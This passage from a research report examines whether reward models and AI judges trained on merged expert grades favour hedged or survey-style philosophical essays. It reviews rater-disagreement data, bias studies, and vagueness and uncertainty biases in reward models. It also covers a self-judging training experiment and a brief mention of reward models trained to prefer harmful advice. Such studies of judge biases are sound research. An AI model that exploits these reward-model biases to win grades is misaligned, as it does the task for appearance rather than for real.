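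Most large disagreements shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart. In one case, raters disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct but still largely agreed about how strong the critique was. That result bears most directly on the disagreement penalty, but it comes from a single critique.

Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters disagreed about what a text meant and continued to find each other's readings implausible. Another concerned a critique of the view that only outside interference can make someone unfree, so poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom. According to the critique, it would be odd to say that a person whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk, but that a person born without legs isn't. Three raters gave the critique overall scores between 0.70 and 0.78, but the fourth found the comparison less compelling and gave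 the critique 0.35.

The last disagreement was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique's objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its overall scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70, a gap nearly as large as the six-point penalty in the earlier worked examples. The raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have considered this objection, in which case raising it adds little. But a reader who cares a great deal about free choice of residence may be more inclined to think the proposal overlooks it, so a disagreement about what the proposal's author had considered can be hard to separate from a disagreement about politics.

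Much of the initial disagreement seems to have been simple error. The main rater, Emery Cooper, rechecked most of her ratings in the test before the meetings and before seeing the others' scores. Her first ratings differed from the eventual group average by 0.123 and her rechecked ratings by 0.077, though the match looks slightly better than it was because the average includes her own final scores. She could consult language models' ratings while rechecking, but the researchers had the impression that rereading helped much more.

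### How far the agreement carries over to essays

A developer collecting grades for a writing judge is unlikely to hold eight-hour meetings about 52 short texts, so ratings made without discussion are a better guide to what the judge would learn from. When Cooper and one other rater both scored a critique, their scores differed by 0.14 to 0.16 on average, depending on the other rater. That is about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, well below the 4 points that a survey essay would need.

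But an average gap can hide a large penalty. If raters took 4 points off one critique in ten because they disliked its conclusion, the average gap would grow by only 0.4 points. Raters also agree more easily on bad critiques, and the dataset has many of them, with an average overall score of a little over 0.3. Cooper and colleagues found that differences near the ends of the scale usually had a clear cause. In the middle, two raters could differ by almost 0.3 on strength without finding any concrete reason.

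The raters also worked on the same project and discussed their disagreements, so they may have come to share standards that philosophers elsewhere do not. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and supplied about two thirds of all the ratings, so a judge trained on the whole dataset would largely learn one person's standards. This avoids merging the standards of rival schools, but most of the data cannot show how those schools would grade.

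A critique also differs from an essay in that it can succeed by finding one bad premise, without giving the right answer. A committed essay on Newcomb's problem has to defend an answer, so its grader has to consider whether the case for taking both boxes, for example, is good enough. A causal decision theorist and an evidential decision theorist could disagree about that even if they agreed about every objection in the essay.

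Cooper and colleagues encountered the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If a position rests entirely on a disputed claim, such as that one should take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, and a critique simply denies that claim, raters can't assess the critique without taking a side. Background theories can also affect a rating. One position was that selecting an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. Its critique relies on person-affecting views, which hold roughly that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. The critique is strong if raters go by how plausible such views first seem, and weaker if they consider the known objections. The raters tried to balance the two approaches but did not always agree on how.

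Thought experiments caused similar trouble because raters' intuitions influenced their scores and were often tied to their conclusions. Philosophers also disagree about how much intuitions should count. In the PhilPapers survey, 49% of respondents accepted or leaned towards intuition-based philosophy as one of the most useful or important methods, and 29% rejected or leaned against it. An essay built on a vivid example might therefore lose points even with graders who accept its conclusion. But Cooper and colleagues found that disputed conclusions and intuitions caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation, though they add that other raters might have produced a different result.

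### Mirror-image arguments about God

An experiment with a different set of philosophers gives less reason for optimism. Tobia, in *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?*, asked people to grade two arguments that were almost identical in form but had opposite conclusions. Both concern a being with "maximal greatness", which necessarily exists and is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. The argument for God starts from the premise that such a being is possible. If we assume that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, then the being exists. The opposing argument starts from the premise that it is possible that no such being exists. A necessary being would exist in every possible situation, so if it is missing from even one, it doesn't exist at all.

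Tobia recruited 64 people in 2013 through a blog widely read by philosophers of religion and theologians. All had studied philosophy or theology, and over 70% had at least a master's degree in a relevant field. About two thirds were theists, and the rest were split evenly between agnostics and atheists. Everyone read both arguments, judged whether each was valid, and rated its strength from 1 to 10.

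On average, theists rated the argument for God 2.43 points higher than the argument against, while atheists rated the argument against 1.20 points higher. Agnostics rated the two about equally, favouring the argument for God by 0.43 points. The effect of belief remained after Tobia controlled for participants' education level and specialisms, so more training did not appear to remove it.

These gaps allow a rough estimate of the disagreement penalty. The penalty on the argument for God is how much lower atheists rated it, on average, than theists did, and the penalty on the argument against God is how much lower theists rated it than atheists did. The two penalties must add up to the sum of the two groups' gaps, 2.43 + 1.20 = 3.63 points, or an average of about 1.8 points per argument. The penalties may have been uneven, because belief had a statistically significant effect only on ratings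 of the argument for God. If the argument against God had no penalty, the penalty on the argument for God would be about 3.6 points.

An average penalty of 1.8 points would not let a survey essay win on any question in the table above. A penalty of 3.6 points would come close. But those thresholds assume that graders take off 2.5 points when an essay gives no verdict. If they took off only 1 point, a survey on Newcomb's problem would beat an essay for taking both boxes whenever the penalty exceeded about 1.6 points. How much graders mind the lack of a verdict therefore matters as much as how much they mind a rival conclusion, and Tobia's experiment included no noncommittal text for comparison.

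Whether the participants were biased is also debatable. Someone who believes that a necessary God exists must deny that such a being could fail to exist, and so must reject the opening premise of the argument against God. If "strong" means having plausible premises, theists and atheists should rate the two arguments differently. Tobia left "strong" undefined because he wanted a broad measure of quality.

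This defence doesn't work for validity, which depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Tobia explained this in the question, yet 88% of theists called the argument for God valid and only 65% called the opposing argument valid. Among agnostics and atheists, the difference was 10 percentage points in each group and not significant, though with about ten people per group the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A grader who lets a conclusion affect a judgment of validity will probably also let it affect an essay mark. A judge trained on those marks will learn the penalty whether or not it was justified.

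An earlier survey by Helen De Cruz, which Tobia discusses, found the same pattern among philosophers of religion and theologians. Theists and atheists each rated arguments for their own view more highly than the other group did. But De Cruz gave respondents only the names of the arguments, such as "the argument from evil", so each side may have been thinking of the best versions of its own arguments and weaker versions of its opponents'. Tobia removed that explanation by supplying the full text.

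Religious belief may be a special case, because people often hold it more deeply than a view about Newcomb's problem, and readers of a blog on the philosophy of religion may be especially invested in the question. Tobia thinks a committed consequentialist should be able to recognise a strong argument whichever conclusion it supports, but he did not test consequentialists.

### Student essays and business proposals

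Studies of university grading mostly concern political views, and they don't point clearly to a disagreement penalty. In a thread of posts in Daily Nous' *Do Professors Penalize Conservative Students?*, Jeffrey Sachs argues that there is no evidence that professors mark down conservative students. He considers the objection that these students avoid a penalty by telling liberal professors what they want to hear. If so, ordinary grades would hide the penalty, because students who expected it would already have changed their essays, just as a policy would adapt to its judge. Sachs answers with a controlled experiment by Musgrave and Rom in which the grades didn't count, so conservative students had no incentive to pretend.

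Bar and Zussman (2012), in *Partisan Grading*, found a link between professors' politics and their grades at an elite American university. Republican professors spread their grades more widely than their Democratic colleagues and gave Black students lower grades relative to white students. This is evidence that groups of graders can differ systematically, but it doesn't show that professors reward essays whose conclusions they share. The difference in spread would matter on a philosophy panel. If Kantians graded from 2 to 10 and an equal number of consequentialists graded only from 5 to 8, the Kantians' preferences would have more influence on the average grade.

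Any estimate of the penalty must also account for how much each grader's own scores vary. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. About three months later, experts rescored some of the proposals. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. Still, if philosophers' grades are as unstable, we can infer almost nothing about the effect of their schools from a one-point gap between a Kantian's and a consequentialist's grades on a single essay. To detect a penalty, researchers would need many essays for each side or repeated grades from the same people.

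Lin and colleagues also tested how well a language model could reproduce each expert's exact scores. After they adjusted the model with a few of the expert's examples, it matched about 33% to 36% of scores for technical validity, market size and specificity, but fewer than 10% for innovativeness, competitive advantage and the need for the product. They suggest that the easier qualities to predict are those a reader can judge from the text alone. This would fit the idea that graders can assess an argument on the page more consistently than its conclusion. But they elsewhere list market size among the qualities that often require outside knowledge, so their explanation doesn't fit all of their results. They also measured how well a model imitated each expert, not how well the experts agreed with one another.

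Another result from Lin and colleagues is a reason not to take graders' descriptions of their own standards at face value. Adding each expert's stated criteria to the information used to adjust the model made it less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. Experts may rely on judgments they can't put into words or, since they wrote down their criteria after the original scoring, may have rationalised their scores. The method of adjusting the model may also be at fault. In any case, a philosopher's assurance that they grade only the argument is weak evidence that they do.

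### What graders are told to reward

Instructions could change both deductions that determine whether hedged arguments score higher. *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Quinn, 2022) reports an experiment in which teachers graded writing samples presented as the work of Black or white students. Racial stereotypes seemed to influence the scores less when teachers had specific criteria in advance. A rubric might also reduce the effect of a philosopher's dislike of a rival conclusion, although graders may think that a false conclusion, unlike a student's race, is relevant to the quality of the writing.

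Instructions can also make an essay lose more marks for not reaching a verdict. Philosophy teachers often ask students to defend a thesis. If such an instruction lowered the survey essay's grade from 6.5 to 5, the survey essay would beat an essay for taking both boxes only if the penalty on that essay were about 6.6 points, up from 4.1. A penalty of 6.6 is well above even the higher estimate from Tobia's experiment. An instruction to give a balanced overview would have the opposite effect.

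The rubric that Cooper and colleagues wrote for critiques shows how detailed such instructions can be. Under this rubric, uncertainty marking is nearly irrelevant. A critique that gives three reasons why a claim "may not hold" gets the same strength score as one that gives the same reasons and calls the claim wrong. Vagueness lowers the clarity score, and a complaint that a position ignores "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight unless the critique identifies them. If someone recommends a policy because of a particular advantage, a reply that the policy could have other downsides, without naming any, will probably get a strength score of zero.

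A judge trained only on this rubric's correctness score would favour hedging, even if its developer didn't intend that. Correctness measures the proportion of statements that are true, so a critique can get a perfect score by making only very weak claims. This helps little under the full rubric, because the overall score depends mainly on how far the critique refutes its target.

Another rule could reward vagueness if developers used the rubric to grade essays by how well they withstand critiques. When a position is ambiguous, raters must give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. This is fair to authors whose critics have misread them, but it also makes vague positions harder to refute. An essay that could plausibly mean either "take both boxes" or "the answer depends on what we mean by choice" would be safe from any critique that defeated only one of those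 claims.

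## Which kinds of hedging reward models and model judges prefer

A judge trained on philosophers' grades may not share their preferences, even if they grade essays exactly as a developer asks. It can learn to reward features that merely tend to accompany good grades, and its earlier training may already bias it towards some kinds of writing. Existing judges prefer vaguer answers but penalise answers that express doubt, so the evidence on whether they favour hedging looks contradictory. All of this evidence comes from texts much shorter than a philosophical essay, and most of it concerns factual or practical questions.

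### Vaguer answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave judges pairs of answers to the same question, one vaguer than the other. They define vagueness as making broad statements that touch on many aspects of a topic without saying anything concrete. They suggest that judges may learn to favour vague answers because vague statements are harder to prove false, so human raters penalise them less.

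The researchers wanted the two answers in each pair to differ in vagueness and as little else as possible. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, first wrote an ordinary answer. It then rewrote the answer to sound comprehensive by mentioning a wider range of considerations without much detail on any of them. Finally, it made the vague version precise again by going deeper into the most relevant point while keeping roughly the same length. The judges compared only the two rewrites, because they might otherwise have preferred a rewrite to the original for some side effect of rewriting, such as smoother phrasing.

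The test used 100 questions about research on how computers process language. Three of the researchers read each pair of answers, and their majority vote was the human verdict. The researchers compared this verdict with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded). They simply asked the language models which answer was better, without giving them a rubric.

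Bharadwaj and colleagues measure skew, the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the vaguer answer, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. A high skew isn't necessarily a fault, because people might prefer the vaguer answers too. A judge can also match people's skew and still disagree with them on many pairs. Suppose people prefer the vaguer answer in 60 of 100 pairs. A judge that prefers it in only 20 of those 60 pairs, but in all of the other 40, has the same skew as people but disagrees with them on 80 pairs.

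On average, the reward models preferred the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half, so they predicted the researchers' preferences no better than chance. The general-purpose models also chose the vaguer answer more often than the researchers did. Vagueness and length were the two features on which these models differed most from human judgment.

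Some of this preference may be for formatting. In one published example, the question is how researchers have studied systems that ask clarifying questions. The specific answer describes a shift towards a particular family of neural networks and what those networks do well. The vague answer has headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges" with little under each. In a separate test of formatting, models in the same study preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. If many of the vague rewrites had headings, the judges may have been rewarding the headings.

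The human judgments have limits too. The three raters had designed the study and regarded vagueness as a flaw. Their agreement score was 85.7%, with a unanimous vote counted as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so they were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs with a clear majority. They also specialize in the same field, so they are unlikely to disagree in the way consequentialists and Kantians do.

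Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected the preference by retraining the reward models. They took pairs from the models' training data in which neither answer was vague, rewrote the worse answer to make it vague, and trained the models to prefer the better one. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, the models chose the vaguer answer 29.8 percentage points less often and disagreed with the human majority 22.7 points less often. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 17 to 43 points and 9 to 36 points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

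This still leaves disagreement on more than a quarter of pairs. Every vague answer in the new training data was also a rewrite of one already marked as worse, so the data never included a vague answer that was better than its rival. A judge retrained on this data might penalise a brief overview even when a reader has asked for one.

### Expressions of doubt

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense questions. They compared direct answers, such as "The answer is 12", with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", a hedge that only expresses uncertainty.

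They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a correct answer with a doubtful opening, a wrong answer with a doubtful opening, and a direct wrong answer. A confident mistake comes last because it gives the reader no warning. But all five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to doubtful wrong ones. When only the correct answer had the doubtful opening, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%, so the penalty for expressing doubt sometimes outweighed being right.

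Fein and colleagues reduced this penalty without retraining the models. A reward model converts a text into a long list of numbers and calculates a score from them. The researchers found the average difference between the numbers for answers that expressed doubt and those for direct answers, then removed that component before the model calculated the score. The adjusted models scored the direct version higher on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the doubtful version higher where they had ranked them wrongly. The models apparently had some information about which questions they were likely to get wrong, but the general penalty for doubt had hidden it. Average accuracy on a broader benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

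A related experiment suggests that developers shouldn't remove all of a reward model's response to confidence. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence on questions they got right. The correlation between preferring confidence and being right ranged from about 0 to 0.35. Removing the models' response to these statements raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model's preference for confidence had been partly justified, so removing it discarded useful information.

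### How both results can be true

The vague rewrites made the answers less specific, but the instructions didn't require any expression of doubt. The doubtful openings lowered the writer's stated confidence without making the answers less specific. A judge that rewards writing for sounding comprehensive and assured would produce both results. On Newcomb's problem, such a judge might prefer a grand remark about the nature of choice to a clear recommendation from a writer who admits to being unsure.

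| Sentence in an essay on Newcomb's problem | Kind of hedging | Closest evidence from existing judges |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not certain, but you should take both boxes." | Uncertainty marking | Fein and colleagues found a penalty in all five reward models |
| "What we should do depends in deep ways on how we understand choice." | Vagueness | Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models preferred the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs |
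| "Evidential decision theorists take one box and causal decision theorists take both." | Survey without a verdict | No direct test known |
| "Take both boxes, provided that your choice cannot affect the prediction." | Justified qualification | No direct test known |

However, nobody has shown that the same reward model has both preferences, because the two studies tested different reward models. The four in the vagueness study were all trained on the same older collection of ratings, while three of the five in the uncertainty study came from a newer generation. Developers have since tried to correct some known faults, for example by selecting training data to discourage wordiness. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise long answers even when they are correct. Similar changes may have weakened the preference for vagueness, so the studies' results could differ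 partly because of the models' ages.

The vagueness test somewhat resembles a comparison of survey and committed essays. GPT-4o was told to cover more topics in the vague version and concentrate on one in the specific version, so the judges may have been rewarding breadth. A good survey of Newcomb's problem is also broad, but it can state each position precisely. Researchers would need to vary breadth and precision separately to find out whether judges would reward such a survey.

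### Whether a judge can learn to prefer hedging

Training can change a judge's preferences. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained reward models to prefer harmful advice on one subject and tested whether the preference spread to other subjects. They also trained a control model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, marking the politer answer in each pair as better.

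The politer answers happened to contain 37% more hedge words (an average of 6.05 against 4.43), although the training was not meant to teach hedging. On 799 new pairs of answers, the correlation between the difference in the control model's scores and the difference in the number of hedge words rose from 0.07 before training to 0.26 afterwards. This suggests that a reward model can become more favourable to hedging even when its trainers intend to reward something else.

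The politer answers were also 29% longer and tended to be less specific, and 41% of them had an exclamation mark, while none of the other answers did. In a published example about afternoon headaches, the preferred answer sympathises with the user and recommends water and breaks. The rejected answer mentions two possible causes, caffeine withdrawal and eye strain, but qualifies them with phrases such as "in many cases" and "usually". The preferred answer is therefore vaguer, even though it has fewer markers of uncertainty. From the dataset as a whole, the model could have learned to favour cautious words, vagueness, length or warmth.

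The correlation rose mainly because everything else accounted for less variation in the scores, not because each hedge word earned more points. Training shrank the average gap between sound and harmful answers from about 37 points to 3, and the scores for different pairs also varied much less. If we treat the reported correlations as ordinary linear ones, a typical difference in hedging corresponded to about 0.9 points before training and 0.6 afterwards.

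A consensus-trained judge could pick up a preference for hedging in the same accidental way. If survey essays win most comparisons on a divided panel and contain more cautious phrases than committed essays, the judge might learn to reward those phrases. It could then give a high score to a committed essay full of "perhaps" and a low score to a survey in confident prose, even though the panel preferred surveys for a reason other than their cautious phrasing.

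Developers may be able to remove such a preference once they know about it. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reducing a reward model's dependence on seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy, which is undue agreement with the user. The paper defines hedging as cautious or uncertain language and confidence as certain or assertive language. It makes sense to separate them, because a text can be low in both. But this definition of hedging covers expressions of uncertainty better than essays that reach no verdict.

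The method first learns which patterns in the reward model's internal numbers correspond to each feature. For hedging, it learns them only from natural differences between answers, while for the other six features it also uses rewrites made to increase or decrease the feature. Its measure of hedging may therefore include other features that often accompany cautious language, such as the politeness in Puri and Prakash's control data.

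Liu and colleagues don't report whether reward models generally favour or penalise hedging. Their method selects features that strongly raise or lower the scores. In three published examples for one reward model, it selected sycophancy, formatting and length every time, confidence twice and verbosity once, but never hedging. This is weak evidence that hedging affected that model's scores less than the selected features did. Combining several corrections improved average accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, but these gains don't show what correcting for hedging alone would do.

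Like counting cautious words, such a correction could stop a judge of philosophy from rewarding necessary qualifications without reducing any preference for surveys. If the judge is a general-purpose model, developers can try instructions instead. When Liu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to grade answers, they told it that hedging disclaimers and a confident tone should not raise the score by themselves. They did not report testing whether this instruction removed either preference.

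### A judge trained on philosophical critiques

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an experiment with texts much closer to philosophical essays. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open language model from Alibaba, on the expert ratings of critiques that Cooper and colleagues had collected. The model assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and the probability-weighted average of the digits determines its rating.

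If the researchers had trained the model only on that average, it could have matched an expert's mid-scale rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. They instead trained it to spread its probability in a bell curve around the expert's rating, which kept its predictions close to the rating and penalized near misses only slightly.

Before training, the model greatly overrated poor critiques. One test set included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model gave them an average of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or above. It also overrated 42 equally poor critiques by humans, but scored only 10% of these at 0.9 or above. After training, it scored none of the critiques in either group that high.

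The untrained model may have mistaken a fluent or confident style for a good argument. The model-written critiques may also have been unusually good at misleading model judges, because the dataset's creators had used such judges to filter them. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers paraphrased the critiques, which suggests that it had not simply memorised particular wording. It could still have relied on superficial features that survive paraphrasing.

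Results on Mandarin translations were less consistent. With the original amount of training, the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of five tests. But in a longer training run on one dataset, its error fell by about half in English and by over 40% in Mandarin, although it learned from only 262 critiques.

This shows that a fairly small number of expert ratings can correct a serious fault in a judge, but the experiment didn't measure hedging. Some of the worthless critiques may have been vague, while others may have attacked a claim the author never made. The result also doesn't show how far the worthless critiques' scores fell after training. One that dropped from 0.9 to 0.6 would no longer be among the highest-scored critiques, but its score would still be much too high.

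The judge also learned mainly from Emery Cooper's ratings, not from a consensus. Most of the improvement came from recognising poor critiques, which graders from every school might reject. Comparing two good essays that those schools rate differently is harder, and improvement on poor critiques is weak evidence of how a consensus-trained judge would choose between them.

### Why factual questions are a weak guide

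No published study appears to have tested whether a reward model or model judge prefers a survey essay to a committed essay on the same philosophical question. Results from factual and scientific questions are a poor substitute, mainly because graders of those questions have little reason to divide into schools. If everyone on a panel knows that 7 × 8 is 56, an answer that surveys several possible products has no advantage over a direct one. On Newcomb's problem, a large part of the panel may mark down a direct answer because they disagree with it. A judge that penalises doubt about arithmetic could therefore still learn from philosophers' merged grades to prefer a survey of decision theory.

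Expressions of doubt also mean something different in philosophy. On a factual question, they often suggest that the writer doesn't know the answer, which gives a judge some reason to deduct points. But a philosopher may know all the main arguments about Newcomb's problem and remain unsure because they seem evenly balanced. Unless researchers know which answers are correct, they can't use the ranking that Fein and colleagues recommend to decide whether a philosopher's doubt deserves a higher or lower score. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their study is limited to tasks with answers that can be checked.

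Vagueness is also harder to identify in philosophy. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose scientific questions for their vagueness test because these call for clear, detailed answers, so a preference for vague answers would plainly be a fault. A philosophical question may call for an abstract answer, and readers may disagree about whether that answer makes a definite claim.

The length of the text also matters. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" makes up more than half of a one-line answer but very little of a 2,000-word essay. In an essay, the penalty might almost disappear, or it might grow with every cautious phrase. A reward model may also react differently to uncertainty that follows a long argument than to uncertainty that opens a short answer. Existing tests can't distinguish these possibilities.

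A direct test would need committed essays for each side, surveys of similar length and quality, and grades from human readers in each school. The human grades would show where a judge's preference for surveys came from. If the panel's merged grades also favoured surveys, the judge would have reproduced the panel's preference, and the cause would be the disagreement penalty or the way the developers combined the grades. If the merged grades favoured committed essays, the judge would have introduced the preference. The two measures from the vagueness study could separate these cases, since both would produce a high skew towards surveys but only the second would produce high miscalibration.

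## What models write after training against a judge of argument

Tests of a judge show which texts it prefers, but not what a policy will learn to write for it. In the closest training experiment, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a small language model to argue about moral dilemmas, with the model itself as the judge. Its answers became more direct, contrary to the hedging prediction, but survey essays had almost no chance to win in that experiment. Other developers have written rules for their judges that discourage hedging or encourage balance, so we can learn little about the effect of merged grades from how commercial models answer contested questions.

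### A tournament of moral arguments

The researchers wanted to know whether rewarding a model for arguing well would also improve its moral judgment. They took moral dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A language model found the dilemmas and translated each into logical statements about the situation and two competing duties. The researchers gave this model an example in which a man steals bread for a starving child, so compassion conflicts with obedience to the law. A logic program then checked that someone could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

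Each dilemma appeared in five prompts, one per ethical framework: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics (which emphasises responsibilities within relationships) and social contract theory (which bases duties on rules that people could agree to). Each prompt instructed the policy to resolve the dilemma strictly within the assigned framework and give a clear recommendation.

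The policy was a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family. It wrote eight answers to each prompt and then judged all 28 pairs of them. It judged each pair in both orders, for 56 judgments per prompt. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

The judge's instructions listed 15 qualities of a good argument, including premises that support the conclusion, clear language and answers to objections that a reader could anticipate. None mentions hedging or commitment. The judge considered all 15, but only its overall preference affected the reward.

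From these results the researchers estimated a strength *s* for each answer, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. It sets the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* at

exp(*s*(*i*)) / (exp(*s*(*i*)) + *ν* exp(*s*(*j*))),

where *ν* is greater than 1. If *ν* were 1.5, for example, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. The researchers then deducted points from answers that were longer than the others in their group, and compared each answer's result with the average of the other seven. The reward therefore depended entirely on how an answer compared with seven others about the same dilemma and from the same framework.

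### How well the judge agreed with people

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments rated by crowd workers. When the judge preferred the same argument whichever order the two appeared in, it agreed with the crowd 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 55.0% when the crowd's scores for the two arguments were close and 93.3% when they were far apart. It had no stable preference in about a third of the pairs. A larger Gemma model was only slightly more accurate, at 80.4%, but it lacked a stable preference in just 10.7% of pairs.

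The policy and the judge were the same model, so training changed both. After training, the judge was about as accurate as before on pairs that both versions could decide, but it had no stable preference in 47.3% of all pairs.

This check shows that the judge could recognise arguments that most people consider good. It doesn't show whether the judge would treat rival schools fairly, because the crowd's scores are merged grades. No one checked the judge's verdicts on the policy's own answers. The researchers compared a judge with three experts on a separate set of arguments, and it agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But that judge was the larger model, which didn't judge the policy's answers during training.

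### More direct answers, but no better judgment

The policy went through the dilemmas twice, and its use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation from the first pass to the second. Much of this rise accompanied an increase in answer length, from about 780 words to 1,078 during training. After adjusting for length, the rise was only 0.26 standard deviations. The length penalty could not prevent the growth because it compared each answer only with the others in its group of eight, and all eight could grow together.

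"Because", "although" and "even if" became less common, while "thus" became more common. The policy used fewer words to give reasons and concessions and more to derive what someone ought to do. But "can", "may" and "might" also became more common under every framework except the Kantian one. Someone measuring hedging by counting those three words might have concluded that the policy had learned to hedge more.

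The researchers also compared the trained policy with the original model on three tests not used in training. These asked for everyday advice, verdicts on moral dilemmas, and the moral of a fable.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect advice, as scored by the model under test | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Indirect advice, as scored by the larger model | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
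| Accepts the user's framing, as scored by the model under test | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Accepts the user's framing, as scored by the larger model | 54.3% | 58.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The fall in indirect advice is the clearest evidence that training did not encourage hedging. The policy learned to be direct on dilemmas from novels, and this carried over to requests for advice, a different kind of question that assigned no ethical framework. The two judges disagreed about how common indirect advice was, and often about individual answers, but both found a large fall.

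The policy's verdicts also became more stable, even though it identified moral dilemmas as ambiguous slightly more often than before (19.1% of the time, up from 16.0%).

But its judgment did not improve. A reply accepts the user's framing when it takes the assumptions in a question for granted, for example by explaining how to make a selfish sister apologise without questioning whether she is selfish. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the most readily available premises, which are often the user's own, but they did not test this explanation. The drop in accuracy on fables was small but statistically significant. Choosing a fable's moral from five options is very different from writing a philosophical essay, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the essays got worse.

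The researchers repeated the training with dilemmas that a language model had invented. They also repeated it with the model's preliminary reasoning included, whereas the main run had trained only the final answers. The same broad pattern appeared each time. With invented dilemmas, about 12% of the advice was indirect, more than in the main run but less than half the original rate. However, they trained each version only once, and always with the same small model.

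These results match one part of the persuasion prediction, since the policy grew more confident without becoming a better judge. They don't show whether it also grew more persuasive, because no human readers assessed its arguments.

### Why a survey essay had little chance

The policy in this experiment became more direct, even though the judge was supposed to consider whether readers would accept an argument and whether it answered likely objections. One might have expected any judge of argument to encourage hedging, because cautious claims are harder to attack than bold ones, and reward models' preference for vaguer answers gives that expectation some support. Given this result, if consensus-trained judges do reward hedging, the cause is probably more specific than a general preference for safe arguments.

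The more specific cause in the hedging prediction is the disagreement penalty. A survey essay can win on averaged grades only if that penalty outweighs the points graders deduct for a missing verdict. The experiment kept the penalty close to zero and made the deduction large.

The penalty was small partly because the judge was a single model applying one list of qualities and had not been fitted to the grades of a divided panel. A bias against Kantian ethics would hardly have mattered, because each Kantian answer competed only with seven other Kantian answers. Taking three points off all eight would have left their rewards unchanged. Bias could still have affected the results, since two Kantian answers can recommend different actions and the judge might have scored one recommendation higher. But the policy could not have avoided a penalty on its framework by surveying several, because it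 was prompted to use only one.

The deduction for a missing verdict was large because the prompt required a clear recommendation. An answer that only set out both duties would not have given one, so the judge would have had good reason to mark it down. Such answers were probably rare in any case. If all eight answers to a prompt reach a verdict, the policy can't learn from comparing them whether an answer without one would have scored better.

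The dilemmas also ruled out some middle positions. Since no action could fulfil both duties, the policy couldn't propose a compromise that satisfied everyone. It could still have argued that one duty slightly outweighs the other, or that the two are evenly balanced. The logic program checked only a simplified version of each story, in which every duty was absolute, so it couldn't assess which duty mattered more.

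The result might be different if the panel is divided and the prompt allows a survey of positions. In the experiment, directness spread from novels to everyday advice, so a policy that learned from merged grades to avoid verdicts on Newcomb's problem might also avoid them on questions where the graders would have welcomed one. This is speculation, since the experiment showed only that directness can spread.

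### Written rules about hedging

Some developers give a judge explicit instructions on hedging, as Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did when training its Kimi K2 model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model compared pairs of its own answers on tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. The judge had first learned from collections of human preferences, and it compared the answers using written criteria. As in the DeepMind experiment, no panel of graders supplied the reward directly.

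One criterion calls for "a single, well-defined answer" when a user expects a choice. According to the report's discussion of limitations, the rules also prohibit disclaimers and hedging, such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot warns that these criteria may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, and may discourage answers that consider several perspectives. As a result, the model "may occasionally overstate certainty". Moonshot doesn't report measuring how often this happens. The judge could also weigh many of the criteria against its own prior preferences, so the written rules may not describe exactly what it rewarded.

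In an essay on Newcomb's problem, a judge using these criteria would penalise the first clause of "I am not certain, but you should take both boxes". It would also penalise a survey of the positions if the user had asked which choice to make. It should not penalise a justified qualification, such as "provided that your choice cannot affect the prediction", but it might if it applied the criteria crudely.

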